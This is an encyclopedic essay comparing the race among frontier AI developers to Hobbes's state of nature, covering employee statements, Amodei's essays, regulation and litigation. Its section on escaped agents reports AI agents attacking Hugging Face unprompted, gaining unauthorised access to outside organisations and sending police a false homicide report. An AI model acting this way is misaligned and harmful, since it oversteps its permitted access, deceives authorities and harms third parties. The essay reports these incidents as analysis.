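# Whether competition among AI developers resembles a Hobbesian state of nature

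## Hobbes's argument and the developers it is applied to

In political philosophy, a state of nature is the condition of people who live without a government. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known account of it in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people live in a state of war when they have no common power over them, meaning an authority strong enough to make them all keep rules and agreements. The desire for gain, mutual distrust and the desire for reputation drive them into it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared this condition to the competition among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and among the governments that back them.

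Hobbes's argument about the state of nature has several steps, most of them in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, and each rests on an assumption that may or may not be true of AI companies. Many people know only his phrase about life being "nasty, brutish, and short", which makes it easy to compare AI competition to the state of nature too loosely.

### From equality to war

Hobbes begins by arguing that people differ too little in strength and quickness of mind for anyone to claim a benefit that others cannot claim as well. The weakest person can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He finds people even closer in mental ability, because most practical judgement comes from experience, and people gain about the same amount of experience in the same time. He sets scientific skill aside because very few people have it. He adds, with some irony, that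 almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that such contentment is usually a sign of equal distribution.

Hobbes's claim that people are equal is not literally true. Hoekstra (2007) argues in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* that inequality would prevent war only if it produced a stable hierarchy. Natural differences do not do this, because the strong remain vulnerable to the weak, someone weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and few people accept that they are inferior. People can be equal in this sense despite large differences in strength, provided that nobody is safe from the rest.

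Hobbes argues that because people have roughly equal ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Usually they want it in order to survive, and sometimes only for pleasure. Living quietly does not keep anyone out of this conflict. If a person plants, sows and builds on a good piece of land, others will probably join forces to take the crop, and perhaps the owner's freedom or life too. Whoever takes the land then faces the same danger from the next group.

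This produces what Hobbes calls diffidence. Pomona College's *The State of Nature* (2024), a set of course notes, explains that he uses the word in an older sense of distrust, not in the modern sense of shyness. Hobbes holds that the most reasonable course for a person who distrusts everyone nearby is anticipation, which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. He regards this as no more than self-preservation requires.

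Anticipation is reasonable only if the side that moves first gains something by it. Hobbes does not argue for this at length, but some evidence supports him. The historian Azar Gat, quoted by Pomona College, compares killing among humans with killing among other animals. Adult animals seldom kill one another, because an open fight is dangerous for both. Humans rely on weapons, so a raider can surprise an adult who is unarmed, and the victim of one raid may have carried out the previous one. Gat conjectures that violence caused around 15 per cent of adult deaths in societies without a state, and around 25 per cent of deaths among men. These figures are rough, but they fit the view that deterrence fails where surprise gives the attacker an advantage.

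The argument so far does not assume that anyone enjoys conquest. Hobbes then adds that some people do, and that they pursue it further than their security requires. Commentators call these people dominators and those who would be content with security moderates. Even a few dominators force moderates to expand as well, because a moderate who only defends will not last long against neighbours who keep growing. The two types may then be hard to tell apart from the outside.

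Finally, people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves. When someone shows them contempt, they try to force a better opinion by harming that person, which also sets an example for everyone else. Hobbes calls this motive glory and says it makes people fight over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion. A reading from Pomona College treats such fights as more calculated than they may look. It draws on an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes counts a reputation for power as a form of power because it attracts people who need protection. On this reading, someone who lets an insult pass looks weak and so loses allies.

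Hobbes gathers these steps into three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. Hoekstra argues that each of the three would be enough on its own to produce conflict. Earlier writers had tended to treat human beings as basically greedy, fearful, or proud, and Hobbes could show any of them that conflict follows from their own premise. A population that mixes the three types reaches conflict faster, because the fearful have the greedy and the proud to fear. Hoekstra also notes that the premises need to be true only of people in general, so a few generous or fearless individuals do not upset the conclusion.

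### What counts as war, and what follows from it

The resulting condition is a war of every man against every man, though there may be little fighting in it. Hobbes defines war as any period in which there is a "known disposition" to fight and no assurance to the contrary, and he calls all other time peace. He compares war to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

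The consequences come more from insecurity than from fighting. People who cannot count on keeping the results of their work have little reason to start any, so there is no industry, farming, shipping, large building, science or literature. They live in continual fear of violent death, and Hobbes calls their lives "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is also no property, since a thing belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as they can keep it. Nothing anyone does is unjust, because Hobbes thinks that injustice requires law and that law requires a common power.

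Hobbes expected readers to doubt this, and asked them to look at their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even against their own household, although they know that there are laws and officers to punish wrongdoers. He also believed the condition existed in parts of America, for which he relied on hostile European reports, in any country that had fallen into civil war, and between sovereign rulers. Hoekstra concludes from these examples that the natural condition returns whenever a government breaks down and can exist between commonwealths that each have a government, so it is not a particular stage of early history.

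Hobbes's example of locked doors shows that people distrust one another even under a working government, but not that they are in a state of war, because the government provides the assurance of peace that war lacks. Similarly, an AI company that guards its secrets or assumes the worst about a rival's plans shows diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust, but the claim that it operates without a common power needs separate evidence.

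### Right, law and the common power

In the state of nature, everyone has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to use one's own power, as one judges best, to preserve one's own life. Because almost anything might turn out to be necessary for survival, and each person is the only judge of what is, this becomes in practice a right to everything, including other people's bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the state of nature as a condition of perfectly private judgement, in which nobody has the recognised authority to settle a dispute or the power to enforce a ruling.

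Reason shows people a way out, through rules Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to everything, provided others do too, and to keep only as much liberty against others as one would allow them in return. Further rules forbid ingratitude, cruelty, arrogance and open contempt. Hobbes says these rules are not strictly laws, because a law is the command of someone with the right to give it, while these are conclusions about what helps people survive. On this reading, they are rules of prudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars disagree, and that some read them as divine commands or as moral requirements of another kind.

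These rules always bind *in foro interno*, meaning that a person must sincerely want them to take effect and make an honest effort towards it. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, only when it is safe to follow them. Hobbes reasons that someone who was modest and kept every promise where nobody else did would make himself prey to others and bring about his own ruin, which would defeat the rules' purpose of keeping people alive. But a person who has good security that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

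This part of the argument resembles what an AI company may say when it claims that it would gladly slow down if its competitors did. Before calling this hypocrisy, Hobbes would ask whether the company has any security that the others would follow, and whether it is sincerely trying to obtain it.

Hobbes thinks that only a common power can supply this kind of security. People must confer their strength on one person or one assembly, which can then punish those who break the rules. He rejects several alternatives. A small alliance fails because a slight addition to the other side can give it a decisive advantage. Members of a large crowd without a single direction hinder one another. A union formed against one enemy, or for one war, falls apart when the enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without a ruler, but they do not compete for honour, and what is good for each of them is also good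 for the rest. Hobbes thinks that covenants, agreements in which one party performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime, also need an enforcer.

A well-known difficulty, which Beitz (1999) observes in *Political Theory and International Relations*, is that setting up a common power seems to require the cooperation that Hobbes has shown to be irrational without one. Somebody would have to take the first step, and it is hard to see who could justify doing so. Conquest avoids this difficulty, and Hobbes accepts that a sovereign may gain power by agreement or by force, in the latter case when the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives.

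### An argument about circumstances

Seventeenth-century readers complained that this account made human beings wicked by nature. In *De Cive*, an earlier book on the same subject, Hobbes denies that it does. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, he writes, nobody can tell them apart, so even the most honest people have to suspect others, anticipate them and defend themselves. He makes a similar point in *Leviathan* after the passage about locked doors. He says that neither he nor the person who locks a door is accusing human nature, and that the passions that lead to conflict are not sins in themselves.

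The argument therefore rests mainly on people's circumstances. Hoekstra notes that Hobbes takes human nature to be the same inside and outside political society. The same motives lead to different conduct depending on whether people can rely on being secure. Applied to AI companies, the argument does not require their leaders to be greedy or reckless, and evidence that a particular executive sincerely worries about safety does not answer it. A sincere executive who cannot identify the insincere ones is in the position that the preface to *De Cive* describes.

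Scholars still disagree about how far circumstances alone explain the conflict in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three explanations that they have drawn from the text. People may be short-sighted about their own interests. They may be fully rational but caught in a situation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. Or most people may be peaceable, but the pride and spite of some push the rest into conflict. The remedy depends on the explanation, since better information would help short-sighted people but do little for rational people caught in such a dilemma.

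Hoekstra argues that Hobbes wrote mainly for people who already had a government, and made life without one sound bleak to frighten them into obeying that government. If so, he may have overstated how bad life without a common power has to be.

Another doubt is whether Hobbes's argument applies to organisations, because his phrase is about every man and AI companies employ thousands of people. His text leaves room for groups. He describes invaders arriving together, uses families and kingdoms as examples, and says people quarrel over slights to their nation or profession. Pomona College suggests that a war of every group against every group would be more accurate, and that the basic dynamics would stay much the same.

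### The companies and the governments behind them

The groups here are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of the day or ones close to them. The leading ones in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The American companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private.

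All of these developers build general-purpose models that can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some speak of systems well beyond that. To get there they need researchers, data, electricity, a lot of money, and compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models.

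The governments of the United States and China have their own reasons to care who leads in AI, including economic growth, military strength and intelligence gathering. The United States restricts the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and China supports a domestic chip industry in response. Each government can make laws for companies on its own territory and punish those that break them, but neither can do this to the other, and no higher authority can do it to both. A claim that "the AI race" is a state of nature may therefore be about companies that share a government, companies that do not, or the governments themselves, and it could be true of some of these relations but not others.

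### The conditions of the comparison

Beitz asked what would have to be true for states to live in a Hobbesian state of nature. He arrived at four propositions: states are the actors, they have relatively equal power, they can order their internal affairs independently of one another, and they cannot expect others to keep rules of cooperation without a superior power to enforce them. The same method suits AI developers, although the list needs to follow chapter 13 more closely. For the comparison to hold in full, six things would have to be true.

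- There is no common power. No authority is both willing and able to make all the developers keep rules and agreements. A law that exists on paper, but that nobody enforces, would not count as a common power for Hobbes.
- The goods are scarce. Developers want things that they cannot all have, such as a limited supply of chips or a lead over everyone else. A growing market that several companies can share does not meet this condition.
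- The developers are roughly equal. They may differ in size and skill, but none is so far ahead that it is safe from the others, and each has some real hope of winning.
- Each has reason to fear attack. Hobbes had violent death in mind. For a company, the nearest equivalents might be theft of its models, loss of its staff or bankruptcy, and it is open to question whether these are close enough for the argument to carry over.
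- Moving first brings an advantage. A developer that waits for its rivals to act ends up worse off than one that acts before them, and cannot easily make up the loss afterwards.
- Agreements are unreliable. A developer that keeps a promise to hold back has no good assurance that the others will do the same.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. The first is indispensable, because Hobbes grants that people under a government have the same passions and distrust, yet live in peace. Equality matters nearly as much. If one developer could overpower the rest, the likely result on his account is a ruler by conquest, which would end the state of nature but which few people would welcome. Scarcity matters less, since on Hoekstra's reading fear or pride could start a war without it. If moving first brought no advantage, frightened parties could protect themselves by building walls, and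 fear would not push them to attack.

The list omits the wish for reputation because Hobbes expects to find it in every society. He thinks how far people dare to go in pursuing it depends on whether there is a power over them to restrain them.

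## The case that the AI race is a state of nature

The case for the comparison starts from distrust. Many people who build frontier AI say they would prefer to go more slowly, but that their own company can't while its rivals carry on. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that in every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Even if all the companies agree that a slower pace would be safer, none wants to be the first to slow down.

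Greed could produce the same race, but on this account mistrust is enough. Companies that are unsure of one another would race even if, like Hobbes's moderates, they wanted to expand only for their own safety.

### What employees of the developers say

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society may need to buy time, but that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They ask the United States government to support an international effort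 to develop those tools, but do not ask for a pause.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list made on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly half therefore worked at Anthropic, and almost all worked at these four American companies. The list is good evidence that a sizeable group of people inside rival American companies see the situation in the same way, but it is not evidence about what Chinese developers would do.

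Some signatories added personal comments, and a few come very close to Hobbes. Chang Sun of OpenAI worries that everyone will go at top speed "out of fear of what other actors will do", which is close to what Hobbes called diffidence. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thinks competition forces the labs to keep their work on catastrophic risks to a minimum, although most industry leaders put the chance of disaster uncomfortably high. The signatories agree less about urgency. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

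Others hope that the statement itself will reduce the distrust. Jeff Klingner of Google writes that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the labs can see that all the others also want to slow down. Hobbes's problem of telling the honest from the wicked would remain, because a list of signatories does not help anyone judge the people who did not sign. An employee's signature also does not bind the employer. OpenAI's own response, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, was more guarded. It said the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerates enough.

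### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signatories, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* reproduces much of his statement, which accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly. He says that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but race anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

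This is close to what Hobbes calls anticipation. A company that could accept coming second to careful rivals has a reason to beat rivals it thinks are reckless, and that reason grows stronger the more seriously it takes the danger. If Coxon is right, concern about safety can therefore speed up the race.

Coxon's statement is one former employee's account of what his colleagues believe, though at least one senior colleague endorsed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon does not think the race is inescapable. In passages quoted by The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he is optimistic about agreements among American labs. He is less hopeful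 about preventing a global race, which he thinks may require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI more acute. He had long thought that companies could manage those risks without slowing down, and gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

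The order of Amodei's proposals reflects the bind. Anthropic commits on its own to admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress, which could weaken Anthropic's position, depend on others accepting them too. They would come first through coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then through whatever agreement those countries can reach with authoritarian governments. Amodei says some of the coordination among companies is legally difficult and needs government support. He also says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about the need to pace frontier development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

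In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is close to Hobbes's second law of nature, which requires people to give up liberty only if others give up as much. OpenAI's revised 2025 safety framework, as 80,000 Hours describes it, allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This resembles Hobbes's view that the laws of nature govern outward conduct only when it is safe to follow them.

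In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for an authority over all the American developers, including his own company. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, sets speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provides for pacing the frontier as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes later passages in which Amodei says that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

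Amodei also thinks competition can improve companies' behavior through what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others to match them. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Hobbes expected anyone who kept the rules alone to be ruined. If Amodei is right, a company that behaves better than its rivals can gain recruits and customers, and companies are less trapped than the July statement suggests. But he concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi argues that a company that races in order to set an example also induces others to race.

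Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, a concern that reflects distrust between countries rather than between companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This follows the order of Hobbes's first law of nature, which is to seek peace first and turn to war only if peace is out of reach.

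### The same pressure on companies and armies

The argument is that each party can act sensibly and all of them still end up worse off. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. Within weeks the product's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that stopping for problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error".

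Older industries offer more serious examples. Ford found that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a crash, calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car, and sold the car anyway. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases support the claim that competition can make companies careless, but they are weak evidence for a state of nature, because competition can evidently damage safety even where a common power exists. Both companies had a government over them, and a jury held Ford liable for deaths and injuries.

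The military version is closer to Hobbes, because no court has authority over the parties. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's commanders put the chance of losing control of an AI weapon at 10 per cent, and the chance of losing a war without it at 99 per cent. They might well build the weapon. Their opponents would reason the same way, and both sides would then run the 10 per cent risk without gaining much advantage. This can happen even if neither side wants conquest, as long as each believes the other will not hold back.

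Writers who name Hobbes have applied him to subjects broader than the AI race. Samuel Hammond applies him to society at large, and a Newsweek analysis of November 2026 applies him to the internet. Neither comparison settles whether the developers are in a state of nature, because a society in which AI weakens the state might come to resemble one even if the developers were on good terms.

### Who gains from the proposed limits

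Critics suspect that companies call for limits because the limits would help them. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost money, which a large company can spare more easily than a new one. A cap on the pace of progress might also keep today's leaders in front. David Sacks, the investor President Trump chose as his AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture on these grounds, meaning that it uses regulation to serve its own interests. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy attracts the charge. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a version of it from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the first essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

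In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled. He notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

These are good reasons to examine the proposed rules closely and to discount what executives say about their own motives, but they do not show that the bind is imaginary. A company may profit from a rule against racing and still be unable to stop racing without it. Karpf himself accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself. The charge is also weaker against Coxon, who left the company and criticised it in public, than against a chief executive.

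Hobbes would not have expected proposals for a common power to be disinterested, since in his account people accept one because each of them gains by it. He forbids people to keep a liberty they would deny to others, and a proposed law can be tested against that rule. A limit that stopped Anthropic and OpenAI at the same point as everyone else would pass, but rules that left the leaders free to continue while compliance costs kept newcomers out would fail.

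### Which of Hobbes's conditions the argument covers

Proponents' most direct argument is that agreements are unreliable. They say a developer has no good assurance that others would slow down if it did, and the July statement is a request for ways to provide that assurance. They also claim that moving first is an advantage, because a company that waits loses customers, money and staff. Automated research could make these losses harder to recover if the first company to achieve it then improved its models faster than the rest.

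They say less about equality, although their argument depends on it. A developer far ahead of the others could slow down for a while without losing its lead. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. In that case, those two would be under strong pressure not to slow down, and the others would be under less. They also say little about scarcity. Customers and skilled researchers are limited in number, but that alone doesn't show that one company's gain must be another's loss.

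The fear is also different, because people in Hobbes's state of nature fear being killed by one another, while Coxon and many of the signatories fear the technology, which in Wolverton's words could do "as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". A developer's main fear about its rivals is that they will win or will build the dangerous system carelessly. The shared danger gives the companies a common interest in restraint that people in Hobbes's state of nature lack, but none of the companies can know from this alone whether the others will act on it.

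The case is weakest in its claim that there is no common power over the developers. That claim is plausible for the United States and China but much less so for the American companies, and the signatories seem to recognise this when they address their request to the United States government. Alberto reports that Trump refused the slowdown that Amodei proposed, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", but a government that declines to impose a limit may still have the power to do so. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the statement, says that antitrust rules, which forbid collusion between competitors, are one of the things that make coordination difficult. If she is right, one obstacle to an agreement among the American developers is a law that they expect the government to enforce.

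## The case that developers are subjects competing under law

The plainest objection to the comparison is that every frontier developer is already subject to a government, whereas Hobbes was describing people who have none. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou. Both cities have police, courts and tax inspectors backed by a national government. On this view, companies can compete hard and distrust one another, as merchants in any town do, without being in a state of war.

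The objection applies to competition between an American developer and a Chinese one only where some government can act on both.

### What the law gives a developer

Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to make rules about which goods people may enjoy and what they may do without interference from fellow subjects, and property begins with these rules. A developer owns its chips, data centres and model parameters because a court would uphold its claim to them, and an engineer who took those parameters to a rival would risk prison.

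Developers also depend on contracts that run for years. They rent computing capacity, borrow money, hire researchers and take payment from customers, mostly from people who have no personal reason to trust them. If an arrangement breaks down, the parties can go to court, and so can outsiders with a grievance. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* notes that the New York Times has sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny.

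An AI company exists only because the law recognises it as a person that can own things, sign contracts and appear in court. If it runs out of money, a bankruptcy court divides what is left among its creditors and its staff look for other jobs, whereas a farmer in Hobbes's state of nature may lose his life along with his land.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) calls the offering one of the largest in history. People buy shares in a developer only if they expect it to keep the results of its work for years, which nobody in Hobbes's state of nature could expect. The company also had to warn investors about risks to its business. It said that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from its own government, and that a federal investigation could bring large costs and force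 changes to its models.

The same legal order may encourage recklessness. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so a developer may have too little financial reason to avoid a very large disaster. This is a fault in the law, and a legislature could correct it, for example by requiring insurance.

### Companies in *Leviathan*

Chapter 22 of *Leviathan* deals with groups of people joined in one interest or one business. Hobbes holds that only commonwealths are independent, and that every other organised group, along with whoever represents it, is subordinate to a sovereign. His examples include the merchant companies of his day, which traded overseas for their members' profit. The people who run such a body have only the powers that its charter and the law allow them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both Delaware corporations, fit this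 description well.

Hobbes thought companies could harm a state. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he lists a great number of corporations among the diseases that weaken it. He describes them as many lesser commonwealths inside a greater one and compares them to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". He also worries about monopolies that gather too much of a country's wealth into a few private hands.

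A reader who fears the power of AI companies can therefore find support in Hobbes, but not for the claim that they compete in a state of nature. The chapter describes companies that grow strong inside a state, like worms in a living body, and may one day help to destroy that state. The state of nature follows if they succeed.

### Regulators and legislatures

Laws rebut the comparison to a state of nature only if someone enforces them. Public authorities took considerable action toward frontier developers in 2026, though most of it is unfinished.

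The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A developer in Hangzhou that wants European customers must therefore satisfy a second authority, although it could avoid this by giving up those customers. The Commission had announced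 no penalties by early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations can follow.

In the United States, several states have acted before Congress. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

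The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, needed no new law to investigate AI developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The Indian Express reports that the agency had taken its first steps before July. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It had brought no formal action against either company by 4 November, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Eight states sued OpenAI in mid-October, arguing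 that ChatGPT harms minors.

Chinese developers are no less subject to government. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. This fits Hobbes's principle that the sovereign decides which opinions threaten the peace and who may speak to large audiences.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

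In 2026, the Pentagon took the harshest action of any government against a frontier developer. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it then dropped all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this account from the company's court petition.

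When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes. The label lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, and won one case and lost the other.

- In California, a federal judge struck down the first designation on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and a permanent injunction now blocks the Pentagon from relying on it.
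- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That statute covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation.

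On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force.

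Anthropic responded to a serious threat to its business by taking the government to court. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows a subject to sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of property or a penalty under an existing law, as if the sovereign were another subject, before judges the sovereign has appointed. But he also holds that nothing a sovereign does can wrong a subject. The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech, so an American developer has more protection against its government than Hobbes thought any subject could claim.

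The dispute is good evidence that the government is strong, but it gives little reason to think the government will use that strength to slow the race. The Pentagon penalised a developer for keeping restrictions on its product, and a rival that accepted every lawful use would not have faced that penalty.

### After the agents got out

In 2026 several developers lost control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some of these agents entered other organisations' systems. These incidents are a useful test of the comparison, because in a state of nature an injured party is the only judge of its own case and has good reason to strike back, or at least to strike first next time.

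The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it involved more than 700 agents, all produced by two OpenAI models during a test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Infobae reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says that OpenAI's models visited the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, although the company says they saw only public information and compromised nothing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that agents also attacked European and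 Australian sites, and that Virkkunen named Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers with similar incidents.

The companies then disclosed incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The FTC demanded records and testimony. A federal task force, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps to lead, ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. No victim is known to have retaliated, and none seems to have needed to, because each could turn to a public authority.

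This is evidence for the legal view, but the test was mild. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable model. The episode shows more about how people react to unintended harm than about what a developer would do if it believed a rival had attacked it on purpose.

The aftermath also exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover models still in testing, which is when these incidents happened. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. Courts may have to settle the dispute, and until they do, a developer can't be sure whether its European regulator has authority over the most dangerous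 part of its work.

### A silent sovereign and an absent one

Hobbes expected gaps of this kind. In chapter 21 he says that much of a subject's freedom depends on "the silence of the law". Where the sovereign has made no rule, people may do as they think best, for example in buying and selling or in choosing a home or trade. The amount of this freedom varies with time and place, because the sovereign can take it back. An Englishman could once use force to remove people who had wrongly occupied his land, until a statute ended that liberty.

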